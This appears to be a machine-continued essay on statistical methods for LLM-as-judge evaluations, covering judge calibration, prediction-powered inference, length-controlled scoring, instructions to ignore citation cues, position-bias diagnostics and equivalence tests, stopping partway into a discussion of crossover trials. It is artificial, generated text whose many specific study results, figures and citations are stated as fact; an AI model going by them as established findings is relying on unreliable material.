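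Checking the error rates would have revealed the problem in biology, but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's values of q0 + q1 − 1 for the two models did not differ statistically significantly. Correcting with Qwen's error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler concludes that passing such a check is necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration between models.

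### A few human labels and many judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to another's. People label a random sample of the new model's answers, and the judge assesses both that sample and a much larger set of other answers. The estimate is the judge's average over the larger set, plus the average of the human verdict minus the judge's verdict on the sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents PPI as an alternative to building better judges, in which the tester accepts the judge's bias and corrects the result statistically.

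In the misbehaviour example, suppose people label 200 of the new model's answers. On average, they will find 20 misbehaving answers where the judge flags 54, a difference of 17 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 27% gives the correct rate of 10%. The tester doesn't need to know that the false-alarm rate has changed.

But the human labels alone would also have given 10%, so the judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. Here it makes the estimate less precise, because its many false alarms make the difference between human and judge labels noisy. If the judge assesses another 10,000 answers, the standard error of PPI is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 human labels alone.

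A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, that depends on how well its verdicts predict the human ones:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge average on the large set − judge average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight here is about 0.32, which reduces the standard error to about 1.9 points. The judge's 10,000 verdicts then improve precision about as much as 55 additional human labels would. With very few human labels, the tester can't reliably estimate the weight or the judge's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can then do worse than human labels alone, and its software requires at least 15 human labels.

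PPI did better than the error-rate formula in Fiedler's biology comparison, but still not well. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval excluded the true difference. With such a poor judge, the estimate has to rely almost entirely on the labels.

A tester can also misuse PPI by taking the labelled sample from another model. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 30% of its answers and a new one in 10%, and the judge has a 30% false-alarm rate and 90% sensitivity on both. The judge flags 48% of the old model's answers, which is 18 points too high. Subtracting those 18 points from the new model's raw score of 36% gives 18%, whereas the error-rate formula gives the correct 10%. PPI with a borrowed sample therefore fails when the judge's average error differs between the models, even if its error rates are the same. Fiedler shows that changing PPI++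 so that it can validly share calibration between models turns it back into the error-rate formula.

The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of outputs from every model under test. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that using one shared pair of error rates never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts, and the average error was as high as 24.5 points for one agent. A method related to PPI, which used random human checks of each agent's runs, kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent. That method's guarantee doesn't depend on the judge, but it requires valid human labels.

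### Adjusting for length

Many judges prefer longer answers. The best-known correction is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports how often the model wins. The length-controlled version fits a regression to these verdicts:

log-odds of winning = a + b × tanh(d/s) + c × h

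Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function limits the influence of large differences. The last term allows the model's advantage to vary with the instruction's difficulty, h. To get the adjusted score, the tester sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

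The regression includes length but not what the extra words contain. If a model wins more often where its answers are longer, b will be positive, whether the judge was impressed by padding or the longer answers included steps the shorter ones left out. Suppose a is zero, b is 1, difficulty has no effect, and a typical answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The model wins about 68% of such comparisons, but its adjusted score is 50%. The adjustment has removed a bias if the extra length was padding, but a real advantage if it was useful explanation.

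Defenders can reply that the adjustment made the scores more useful. Dubois and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made the test harder to game. Telling the baseline model to be brief or wordy moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its adjusted rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. This is good evidence that the raw scores gave too much credit for length overall, but it doesn't show that the adjustment is right for a particular model whose longer answers really are better.

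The reply is harder to make when people cast the votes. Chatbot Arena later added its own adjustment for length and formatting to rankings based on human preferences. Agreement with those preferences can't justify the adjustment, because it is meant to remove part of what people preferred. The adjusted ranking measures something different, namely which model people would choose if the answers were similar in style.

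Human labels can separate an LLM judge's bias from differences in quality. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and combining the results. Suppose 50% of short answers and 70% of long ones are good. The judge accepts 85% of good short answers and 20% of bad ones, but 95% of good long answers and 40% of bad ones. Its raw scores are 52.5% for short answers and 78.5% for long ones, a gap of 26 points. Correcting each group with its own error rates gives 50% and 70%, which removes the 6 points due to the judge and keeps the 20 that reflect quality.

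*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs, while *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves errors that vary with the input to future work. The main obstacle to correcting each group separately is the number of human labels needed. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 human labels, the groups that had enough labels covered only 21% of the runs to be scored, and with 4,800 they covered 80%. Even with 4,800 labels, correcting group by group was off by 7.7 points on average, whereas human checks on a random 12% of the runs kept the average error to about 2 points.

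## Does telling a judge to ignore a cue cost it real distinctions?

Testers can also correct an LLM judge before it answers, by telling it that citations, length or source labels don't make a response better. Unlike statistical calibration, this requires no estimate of the judge's error rates. But the instruction may also change which real differences between responses affect the judge's verdict.

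Researchers usually test instructions to ignore a cue on pairs of answers that are equally good apart from the cue. A fair judge would call each pair a tie, so more ties count as success. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured bias this way and found that four of five judges strongly preferred answers with visual formatting to the same content in plain prose. On this measure, a judge that answered "tie" to everything would show no bias. Soumik also included 25 pairs in which one answer was truncated. A judge that always answered "tie" would fail these, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. But truncation is easy to spot, so this check can't show whether a judge still notices smaller differences.

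### Citations that add no content

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to find out what happens to those smaller differences. They took 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document, and wrote two answers to each. Both answers had the same content, but one also displayed source titles, citation markers or similar signs of research.

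When asked only which answer was better, GPT-5.5 chose the cited one 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Nearly all their other verdicts were ties. The judges were responding to the source labels, not the extra length. When the researchers added only source labels to an answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer 58.8% of the time, but when they padded an answer without citing anything, it chose the unpadded version 99.5% of the time. When strictly instructed to disregard citations, all three judges called a tie on every pair, which is a perfect correction by the usual measure.

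### Answers with a missing step

In other pairs in the benchmark, both answers reach the same correct conclusion but differ in quality. In 100 pairs with a moderate gap, the plain answer gives all the necessary evidence, while the cited answer omits or weakens one step. For example, both answers to a question about where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled give Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain one includes both facts that lead to that conclusion. Two human annotators, who did not know which answer was meant to be better, both preferred the plain one in 91 of the 100 pairs. In another 100 pairs, with a soft gap, the plain answer is only slightly more specific, and both annotators preferred it in only one pair.

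Zhao and colleagues gave the judges five increasingly strict instructions and showed them every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer on the moderate gaps. Almost all the remaining verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
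| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish | 99.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
| Judge correctness first, then support and specificity | 99.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 43.0% |
| Call a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 25.5% | 52.0% |

The collapse in the last row follows partly from the instruction itself, which tells the judge to call a tie even if one answer has more detailed support or more specific reasoning. The moderate pairs differ in just these ways. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction, and Gemma kept more of its resolution by not following it. Zhao and colleagues treat this level as a stress test and don't recommend it.

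The losses under the milder instructions are more worrying because those instructions still let the judge prefer a better-supported answer, and the correctness-first one even tells it to use support as a tiebreaker. Claude still called a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, of which the human annotators had considered only five to be ties. The published rates imply that it tied in both orders on 15 of these pairs and in only one order on the other 27. So the instruction made many of Claude's verdicts depend on order, as the "Equal" option did for some judges of summaries.

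Without any warning, the judges chose the better answer in at least 99.5% of the moderate comparisons, so there was no bias to correct there. The bias did affect the soft gaps, where GPT-5.5 chose the slightly vaguer cited answer half the time. The mildest warning stopped all three commercial judges from doing this, and it lowered the rate at which they chose the better answer on the moderate gaps by at most three points. Stricter instructions could not improve on that and mostly added ties. Zhao and colleagues tabulate only plain and strict judging for the equivalent pairs, so their results don't show whether the mild warning would have been enough there too.

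How well a judge keeps real distinctions also depends on the judge and the task. In 50 more pairs about financial calculations, the cited answer left out a step of the arithmetic. Under the correctness-first instruction, DeepSeek chose the better answer 46% of the time, while Claude did so 94% of the time. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing under this instruction on the HotpotQA pairs. In a separate comparison of full answers with and without citations, the same instruction led it to call a tie 398 times out of 400, compared with 29 times under plain judging. So for GPT-5.5, this instruction removed nearly all of the bias and kept the moderate distinctions.

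A test using answers with obvious errors would probably have missed these losses. When one answer was wrong, the commercial judges chose the correct one at least 93% of the time. However, the paper's tabulated figures come from a version that removes the citations before judging, not from the strictest instruction.

### Three meanings of a tie

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a tie depends on the pair. If the two answers are equivalent, a tie is the correct verdict. If people can't agree on which is better, a tie may be calibrated, meaning that the judge is unsure where people are. If people clearly prefer one answer, a tie means that the judge has lost resolution.

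The evidence for calibrated ties is the weakest of the three. At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of the soft pairs, and the commercial judges' tie rates on these pairs were similarly high under the two middle instructions. But a judge that called everything a tie would also match the annotators here, so only the moderate pairs can distinguish such a judge from a calibrated one.

An overall tie rate doesn't separate correct ties from missed distinctions. Suppose a test contains 100 equivalent pairs and 100 moderate ones. A judge that calls a tie on exactly the equivalent pairs has a tie rate of 50%, and so does a judge that calls a tie on half the pairs at random.

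Whether a tie on a moderate gap is a mistake also depends on what the tester wants to measure. If only the final answer matters, the strictest instruction is right and the missing step is irrelevant. The instruction is harmful when the tester also cares about evidence and reasoning but assumes the instruction removes only a preference for citations.

### Removing the citations before judging

Zhao and colleagues also tried hiding the citations from the judge. A model first converts both answers into records with the same fields, including the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support and unsupported claims. It leaves out source titles and citation markers. The judge then compares the records without seeing the original answers.

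With this method, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate comparisons and never chose the worse one. The researchers conclude that a judge can ignore citations without losing these distinctions if the records preserve them. An earlier version that kept only what mattered for correctness could lose the differences in support, so choosing the fields needs as much care as wording an instruction.

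The two-step method used about four times as many tokens as a single judgment and cost five to six times as much, or roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. It can also introduce errors. When DeepSeek compared full answers with and without citations, it failed to call a tie 28 times in 400 with the two-step method, compared with five times under plain judging.

A more serious caveat in the paper is that the records have a field for missing support, so the model may already find the flaw in the first step and the judge may only have to read it there. The high recovery rate therefore doesn't show that hiding the citations restored the judge's own ability to compare the answers. One way to check would be to remove that field and see whether the judge still chose the better answer.

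### Judges that correct themselves

Other evidence is more favourable to correction by instruction. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 examples of each. One method warned the judge about the bias by name in the instructions. The other asked the judge to criticise its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again.

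Self-criticism improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. It raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% on mathematics answers of different lengths. Naming the bias helped in 13 combinations, made no difference in one and made results slightly worse in seven, including all three for formatting. Naming the bias worked best against fake citations, where it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. Self-criticism raised it only to 84.4%, because Claude often identified a citation as fabricated but still judged its own verdict to be unbiased.

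These results don't contradict TraceJudgeBench, because Yin and colleagues did not test moderate gaps separately. Most of their examples pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and TraceJudgeBench suggests that judges keep that distinction. Two of the seven tests used ordinary chatbot replies, which may include smaller differences, but the study doesn't report results by size of difference. The judges also had to choose one of the listed answers, so the study could not show whether they had become more likely to call ties.

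Another weakness of the design is that the cue always accompanied the wrong answer in the tests for fake citations, confident wording and polished formatting. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation test, even if a bias against citations had replaced a bias toward them. TraceJudgeBench guards against this by including pairs in which the answer with the citation is correct.

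### Corrections that overshoot

Some evidence suggests that judges do overcorrect. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges on examples with misleading cues instead of instructing them to ignore the cues. They then tested the judges on pairs of answers with added cues meant to favour the worse one. Before training, these cues reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 71.8% to 61.4%. After training, the model scored 72.1% without the cues and 77.4% with them.

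A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well with and without them. The model's higher score with cues suggests that it had partly learned to treat a cue as a sign of the worse answer. Such a judge would be unfair to good answers that include citations or careful formatting. Rewriting the answers to add the cues may also have made some pairs easier, but before training they were clearly harder for the same model.

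An instruction can also strengthen the bias it is meant to remove. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which models tended to favour the second of two responses. When the options were labelled (A) and (B), telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one set-up where choices had been more balanced, models chose option A only 26.6% of the time after receiving the instruction.

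The models may have assumed that position bias means favouring the first option and leaned further towards the second. Padolsey doesn't test this explanation, but the warning that Yin and colleagues used does describe position bias as a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. That warning made two of their judges more consistent across orders and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less so. Order counterbalancing would conceal such a change.

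### A cured judge or one that has stopped deciding

A judge may call more ties either because it can no longer tell the answers apart or because it now requires a larger difference before choosing one. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the standard terms for this distinction, sensitivity and criterion, to language models. Sensitivity is how well an observer can separate two kinds of case, and the criterion is how much evidence it requires before giving a particular response.

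Suppose a judge forms a noisy impression of how much better one answer is than another. When the gap is moderate, the impression averages 2 in favour of the better answer, with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge calls a tie unless the impression exceeds a criterion of 1 in either direction. The judge then picks the better answer 84% of the time and almost never picks the worse one. If an instruction raises the criterion to 3, the judge picks the better answer only 16% of the time, and still almost never picks the worse one. If the criterion stays at 1 but the judge stops noticing the difference, so that its average impression is 0, it picks each answer 16% of the time. Both changes reduce correct choices by the same amount, so we can only tell them apart by also counting wrong choices.

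By this test, Claude could still detect the moderate gaps under the strictest instruction but had mostly stopped acting on them. It chose the better answer 11% of the time and never chose the worse one.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) compared a neutral instruction with one that was stricter about declaring a winner, using 204 comparisons with a known better answer. With the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices fell from 168 to 120 and its wrong ones from 35 to 16, while its ties rose from 1 to 67. This looks like a higher criterion for declaring a winner. Qwen3.6's correct choices also fell, from 178 to 162, but its wrong ones rose from 23 to 28, which a higher criterion alone can't explain. That increase is small enough to be chance, and the paper says its counts can't separate a higher criterion from a weaker ability to tell the answers apart.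 Two newer judges lost at most five correct choices. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6 never preferred one of two identical answers under either instruction, so a test on identical pairs would have shown neither a benefit nor a cost from the strict instruction.

Testers can get more information by asking for a score instead of a verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected scores from seven judges of whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then set the cut-off between verdicts so that harmless rewording rarely changed them. The verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of edits that people agreed had made the claim stronger or broader. These judges had received no special instruction to ignore a cue, so a tester needs scores from before and after a correction to know whether it caused the insensitivity.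 If the better answers still score higher after the correction, a lower cut-off would recover the lost choices, but no cut-off will help if the scores have become equal.

The tester can also make the judge choose whenever it has called a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar test on pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally although the reference labels favoured one. When asked to compare the answers directly, GPT-5 chose one 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. If the tester asks in both orders, a judge that guesses or goes by position will be right about half the time, so a clearly higher rate shows that the ties concealed a real distinction. The cue should accompany the better answer as often as the worse one, because otherwise a judge could pass by following the cue or by avoiding it.

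## What should be reported beside a corrected score

A paired diagnostic is a second measurement that shows what a correction removed. One example is making a judge choose after it has called a tie. Each correction discards something different, so each needs its own diagnostic.

Published work already proposes some of the diagnostics in the table. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) measure how judges respond when two answers change places, in *Judging the Judges* (not Soumik's paper with the same main title). The documentation for pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing texts, reports similar figures in *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*. A group of Princeton University researchers, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), recommends reporting the variation between runs on each task, the effect of rewording and the worst outcomes. Faghih and colleagues' strict accuracy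 also measures the effect of rewording, and Zhao and colleagues' pairs with a missing step test how an instruction affects a judge. The other entries in the table are inferences from the experiments described earlier.

| Correction | What to report beside the score | False reading it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order counterbalancing | Results in each order, signed position effect, swap-flip rate, changes when the order stays the same | Answering by position looks like balance or indifference | Published proposals |
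| Averaging over sampled answers | Variation between runs on each task | Unpredictable failures look like a fixed set of hard tasks | Published proposal |
| Averaging over training seeds | The result of every training run | The average looks like the behaviour of one model | Inference |
| Prompt ensemble | Results for each wording, share of questions right in every wording | A model that fails when reworded looks reliable | Published proposals |
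| Calibration | Raw score, the judge's error rates on each model evaluated, number of human labels | A change in the judge's errors looks like a difference between models | Inference |
| Instruction to ignore a cue | Verdicts with and without the instruction on pairs with small known differences | Lost resolution looks like a cured bias | Published proposal |

The order row needs several figures because a reader can't work out the swap-flip rate from the totals in each order. Suppose a judge prefers model X's answer on 50 of 100 pairs in each order. The swap-flip rate is 0% if those are the same 50 pairs both times, and 100% if they are the other 50 after the swap. To calculate the rate, the tester has to compare the judge's two verdicts on each pair.

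### Three measures of position bias

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges and collected over 150,000 evaluation instances. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks, drawn from MTBench, where they had to pick a winner, and DevBench, a software development benchmark on which they could also call a tie. The study uses three metrics:

- Repetition stability is the share of repeated answers to a prompt that match the most common one, averaged over prompts.
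- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Without ties, it is one minus the swap-flip rate.
- Preference fairness is −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer, 1 for one that always picks the second, and 0 for one with no overall lean.

Repetition stability helps check whether an apparent position effect is due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored at least 0.95 on both benchmarks, but a judge that flipped a coin would score 0.75 on average. That baseline is high because the researchers repeated each prompt only three times, and at least two of three answers to a two-option question must agree.

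The formula for preference fairness reduces to a subtraction. If a judge favours the first position on f pairs and the second on s pairs, the raw score is s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f), which equals s − f. Rescaling divides this by the total number of pairs. The metric is therefore a signed average of the bias, so opposite biases cancel. GPT-4-Turbo had a nearly perfect fairness of 0.02 on MTBench, but its position consistency was only 0.75. These figures imply that it favoured the second position on about 13.5% of pairs and the first on about 11.5%.

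A corrected score should also be reported with the share of judgments that failed. On DevBench, 96% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's judgments failed, for reasons such as ignoring the required format. The few that remained gave it the highest position consistency of all 15 judges, 0.92, and a fairness of exactly 0. Shi and colleagues mark both figures as invalid.

The study also found that judges were more consistent when one model's answers were much better than the other's. This is partly a result of how the researchers measured the quality gap. They used the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and makes the gap look smaller. Measured this way, the gap can't exceed half the position consistency, so a gap of 0.4 requires consistency of at least 0.8. Position may well matter most between similar answers,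 as other studies suggest, but a corrected score is a poor measure of similarity for testing this.

Results from pairwiseLLM show why a report should include both a judge's consistency and the direction of its inconsistent verdicts. In a 2025 experiment, judges compared 20 short texts in all 190 possible pairs and in both orders. With one of the prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both without extended reasoning, each gave consistent verdicts on 88.4% of the pairs, leaving 22 inconsistent. The published shares imply that Haiku chose the text shown first both times on 14 of these pairs and the text shown second on 8, while Opus chose the text shown second on all 22. The prompt told the judges not to default to the first text, which may have contributed to Opus's lean toward the second.

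The original analysis gave Opus's lean a p-value of 0.027, which greatly understates the evidence. It treated all 380 answers as independent, although 168 pairs had the same winner in both orders and so gave no information about a lean. The package now uses a paired test that counts only the inconsistent pairs. If Opus had no lean, each of these would be equally likely to favor either position, and a 22–0 split would happen by chance about once in two million tries. The true probability is higher because the pairs share texts and so are not independent.

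### Diagnostics can cancel too

The models in *Fragile Preferences* went from favoring the first option to favoring the second as the quality of the options fell, so their position effects can cancel in a signed average. Suppose a test contains 50 good pairs and 50 poor ones, and a model chooses the first option 80% of the time on the good pairs and 20% of the time on the poor ones, regardless of which option is placed first. The signed position effect is +60 percentage points on the good pairs and −60 on the poor ones, so the average is zero.

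The swap-flip rate does not cancel, but random answers also contribute to it. In this example, two answers disagree 68% of the time if the tester swaps the options between them and 32% of the time if the order stays the same. The excess is 36 points. In general, if answers are independent draws and the tester repeats both orders equally often, the excess on each pair is

(p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are, as before, the chances of choosing x when it comes first and second. A square can't be negative, so opposite biases can't cancel. Here the effect is 0.6 in one direction or the other on every pair, and 0.6² is 0.36.

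Averaging the absolute differences gives misleading results when there are few answers, a problem the excess over repetition doesn't have. Suppose a model guesses at random and the tester collects ten answers per order. The true position effect is zero, but the observed absolute difference averages 18 points by chance.

An overall figure can dilute an effect that is strong on a few questions, so testers should also break the diagnostics down by topic, option quality and prompt layout, using groups chosen before they see the results. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro strongly favoured the second answer on MTBench, with a fairness of 0.30, but slightly favoured the first on DevBench, at −0.05. Calibration has the same weakness, because an error rate pooled over several models would hide a judge's tendency to reject one model's correct answers.

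### Inputs with a known result

A tester can check any of the corrections with control inputs, whose correct results are known in advance. Earlier experiments used such inputs separately, and the case for using them together as a standard set is inferred from those experiments' results.

In the identical-options control, the model chooses between two copies of the same text. The corrected score should be 50% under every seed and wording, and calibration should not change that. The raw answers are more informative, because if the model favors one copy, the cause must be its position or label. If a model picks the first copy 90 times in 100, the first position has an advantage of ln(90/10), or about 2.2, on the log-odds scale. The model would need an equally strong preference for an option's content to choose it even half the time in the second position. The control therefore gives a rough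 idea of which preferences the main test will miss.

The estimate is rough because a model may detect that the options are identical and answer differently than it would if they weren't. In the study by Usami and colleagues, two judges never preferred one of two identical answers but still made mistakes on pairs with a known winner. A judge that passes this control may still have a position effect when the options are similar but not identical.

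Content-free prompts keep the format of the test but remove the question or replace the options with placeholders, which shows how the model responds to the format alone. The calibration experiments showed that this response can differ from the model's behaviour on real content, so these prompts are better for detecting possible bias than for calculating a correction. If the model spreads its answers across the slots in the same way with and without content, the spread is no evidence that it used the content. The tester should then check whether the model keeps choosing the same options when they move to different slots.

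A planted difference checks for the opposite problem, an evaluation that can't find a difference when there is one. The tester makes one option better in a known way, for example by offering $2 million instead of $1 million for the same cause, or by removing a step from one of two answers. The better option should come first half the time. The planted differences should vary in size, because almost any judge notices a large one, such as an answer that stops in the middle. The useful result is the smallest difference that the model detects in both orders.

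The same idea works for calibrated rates. The tester can mix 100 misbehaving answers with 900 harmless ones, all from the new model and labelled by people, and check whether the corrected rate is near 10%. A result of 0% would show that the borrowed error rates, which made a misbehaving model appear harmless, are wrong for the new model.

### A claim of indifference needs a margin

Suppose a model chooses x in 12 of 20 answers. A standard test finds no significant difference from 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the data are compatible with both indifference and a strong preference for x. Failing to find a preference doesn't show that there isn't one, and small tests are the most likely to miss a real preference.

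An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of indifference. The tester first states a margin, such as 45% to 55%, within which a preference would be too small to matter. The data must rule out both a true share of 45% or less and a true share of 55% or more. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely inside the margin. With 20 answers, even a 10–10 split fails, because its interval runs from about 32% to 68%. If the true share is exactly 50%, the tester needs about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of passing.

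Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic drug can replace a branded one. They compare the drugs' average bioavailability, measured by how much of each drug reaches the blood. As Ocaña, Sánchez and Carrasco explain in *Carryover negligibility and relevance in bioequivalence studies*, the drugs count as equivalent if the data rule out a ratio of the two averages below 0.80 or above 1.25.

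An equivalence test on the corrected score is not enough for a language model, because a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50% after correction and passes. The margin should therefore apply to the options rather than the score, using the test in which one option is slightly improved.

In the earlier example, the tester added $500 to a car or to a holiday. To pass, the model must choose the improved option in both orders. Let d be how much more the car is worth to the model than the holiday, and let b be the position bonus, the value the model adds to whichever option is listed first. When listed second, the improved car wins only if d + 500 > b, and the improved holiday wins only if −d + 500 > b. Both hold only if the size of d is less than 500 − b, so a model that passes has a preference and a position bonus that are each less than $500. A model that answers by position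 fails. Real answers vary, so the tester would repeat each question and require a clear majority for the improved option in all four cases.

### From raw counts to a conclusion

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would rather fund libraries or parks. The tester uses 40 pairs of projects, each with one library and one park, and asks the model about every pair ten times in each order, which gives 800 answers.

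| Order | Chose the library | Chose the park |
|---|---|---|
| Library first | 380 | 20 |
| Park first | 20 | 380 |

The model chose libraries in 400 of 800 answers, so the corrected score is 50%. Treating the 40 pairs as the sample gives a 90% interval from 45.7% to 54.3%, which lies within a five-point margin around 50%. In a first draft, the tester writes, "The model is indifferent between libraries and parks."

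The raw counts already contradict this. The model chose libraries 95% of the time when they came first and 5% when they came second, a position effect of 90 points. Matching the answers pair by pair shows that it always chose the first option on 36 of the 40 pairs, the library on two, and the park on two. Its answer never changed when the tester repeated a question in the same order, so it wasn't guessing.

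The tester then runs three controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 pairs of identical projects, asked five times each | Chose the first copy in 98 of 100 answers |
| 20 pairs with $10 million and $1 million for the same project | Chose the larger sum in both orders on 19 pairs |
| 20 pairs with $1.2 million and $1 million for the same project | Chose the larger sum in both orders on 2 pairs, and the first option in both orders on 18 |

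The model can read the options, since it nearly always chose the larger sum when the difference was tenfold. But it usually chose $1 million over $1.2 million if the smaller sum came first. On the 36 pairs it answered by position, it may have no preference between a library and a park, or one too weak to overcome the effect of position.

The final version could read: "With the order of the options counterbalanced, the model chose libraries in 50% of answers. On 36 of 40 pairs, it chose whichever option came first, so the 50% is not evidence of indifference. On the other four pairs, it chose the library in two and the park in two. In control questions, position usually outweighed a 20% difference in funding but not a tenfold one. The test can't show whether the model has a weaker preference between libraries and parks."

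### What current guidance recommends

The NAAIMES guidance covers some of the table's recommendations. It advises evaluators to report uncertainty, run several trials per item, check graders for bias and compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But it doesn't mention the order of answer options, and it excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Studies of models' preferences are closer to these than to the ability tests that the guidance mainly addresses.

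According to a footnote in the same document, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A 50% score produced by position answering is reproducible but is not a valid measure of preference. The validity requirement therefore gives testers a reason to check for position answering, but it doesn't specify which figures to publish.

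NIST describes the practices in its draft as voluntary. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft tells evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results that include both orders would let readers calculate the swap-flip rate themselves. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, the Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend reporting run-level variance. They point out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time, even if both have the same accuracy.

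NIST's *New Report* introduces a separate publication on statistical models for benchmarks and warns that common methods can mix up different notions of performance. NIST applies the approach to 22 language models and three benchmarks, dividing the variation in results among its sources. This division is useful for several of the diagnostics in the table, but a statistical model can separate the effect of order only if the data include the order the tester used.

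### Cost and selective reporting

Most of the diagnostics take little extra work. A tester who has averaged over orders, wordings or seeds already has the separate results and only needs to publish them. In the example of libraries and parks, the test used 800 answers and the controls required another 180. Human labelling takes the most work, because every new model needs its own labels. NAAIMES acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources but does not say which practices they should prioritize. For a test of preferences, reporting the results in both orders is a sensible minimum.

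A more serious objection is that extra figures give testers more opportunities to choose the ones they like. A developer could advertise GPT-4-Turbo's fairness of 0.02 and leave out its consistency of 0.75. A critic could run many diagnostics and publicise only the one that failed. A sound evaluation that undergoes six independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 26% chance of failing at least one.

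Preregistration limits both problems. The tester writes down the diagnostics, groups and margins before collecting data, then reports all of them whatever the results. NAAIMES describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. Publishing the individual answers also helps, because others can then calculate any diagnostic the tester left out.

### Why a diagnostic should not choose the analysis

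For decades, medical statisticians used the result of a diagnostic test to choose their analysis, and they found that this made their results worse. Testers may be tempted to do the same with position bias, using the average of both orders if a test finds no bias and switching to another analysis if it finds some.

In a crossover trial, every patient takes drug A in one period and drug B in another. One randomly chosen group takes A first and the other takes B first. Each patient provides their own comparison, much as each pair of options does when a tester swaps their order. The main danger is carry-over, in which the first drug still has an effect when doctors measure the second. Carry-over can't affect the first period, but comparing the drugs in that period alone discards half the data and depends on how similar the two groups are.

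In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure. Researchers first test for carry-over, at a significance level of 10% or even 15% because the test often misses it. They then analyse both periods if they found no carry-over, and only the first period if they did. The US Food and Drug Administration once recommended this procedure, and the software at the drug company Senn joined in 1987 ran both stages automatically. Senn describes the procedure's problems in *Testing Times* (2020).

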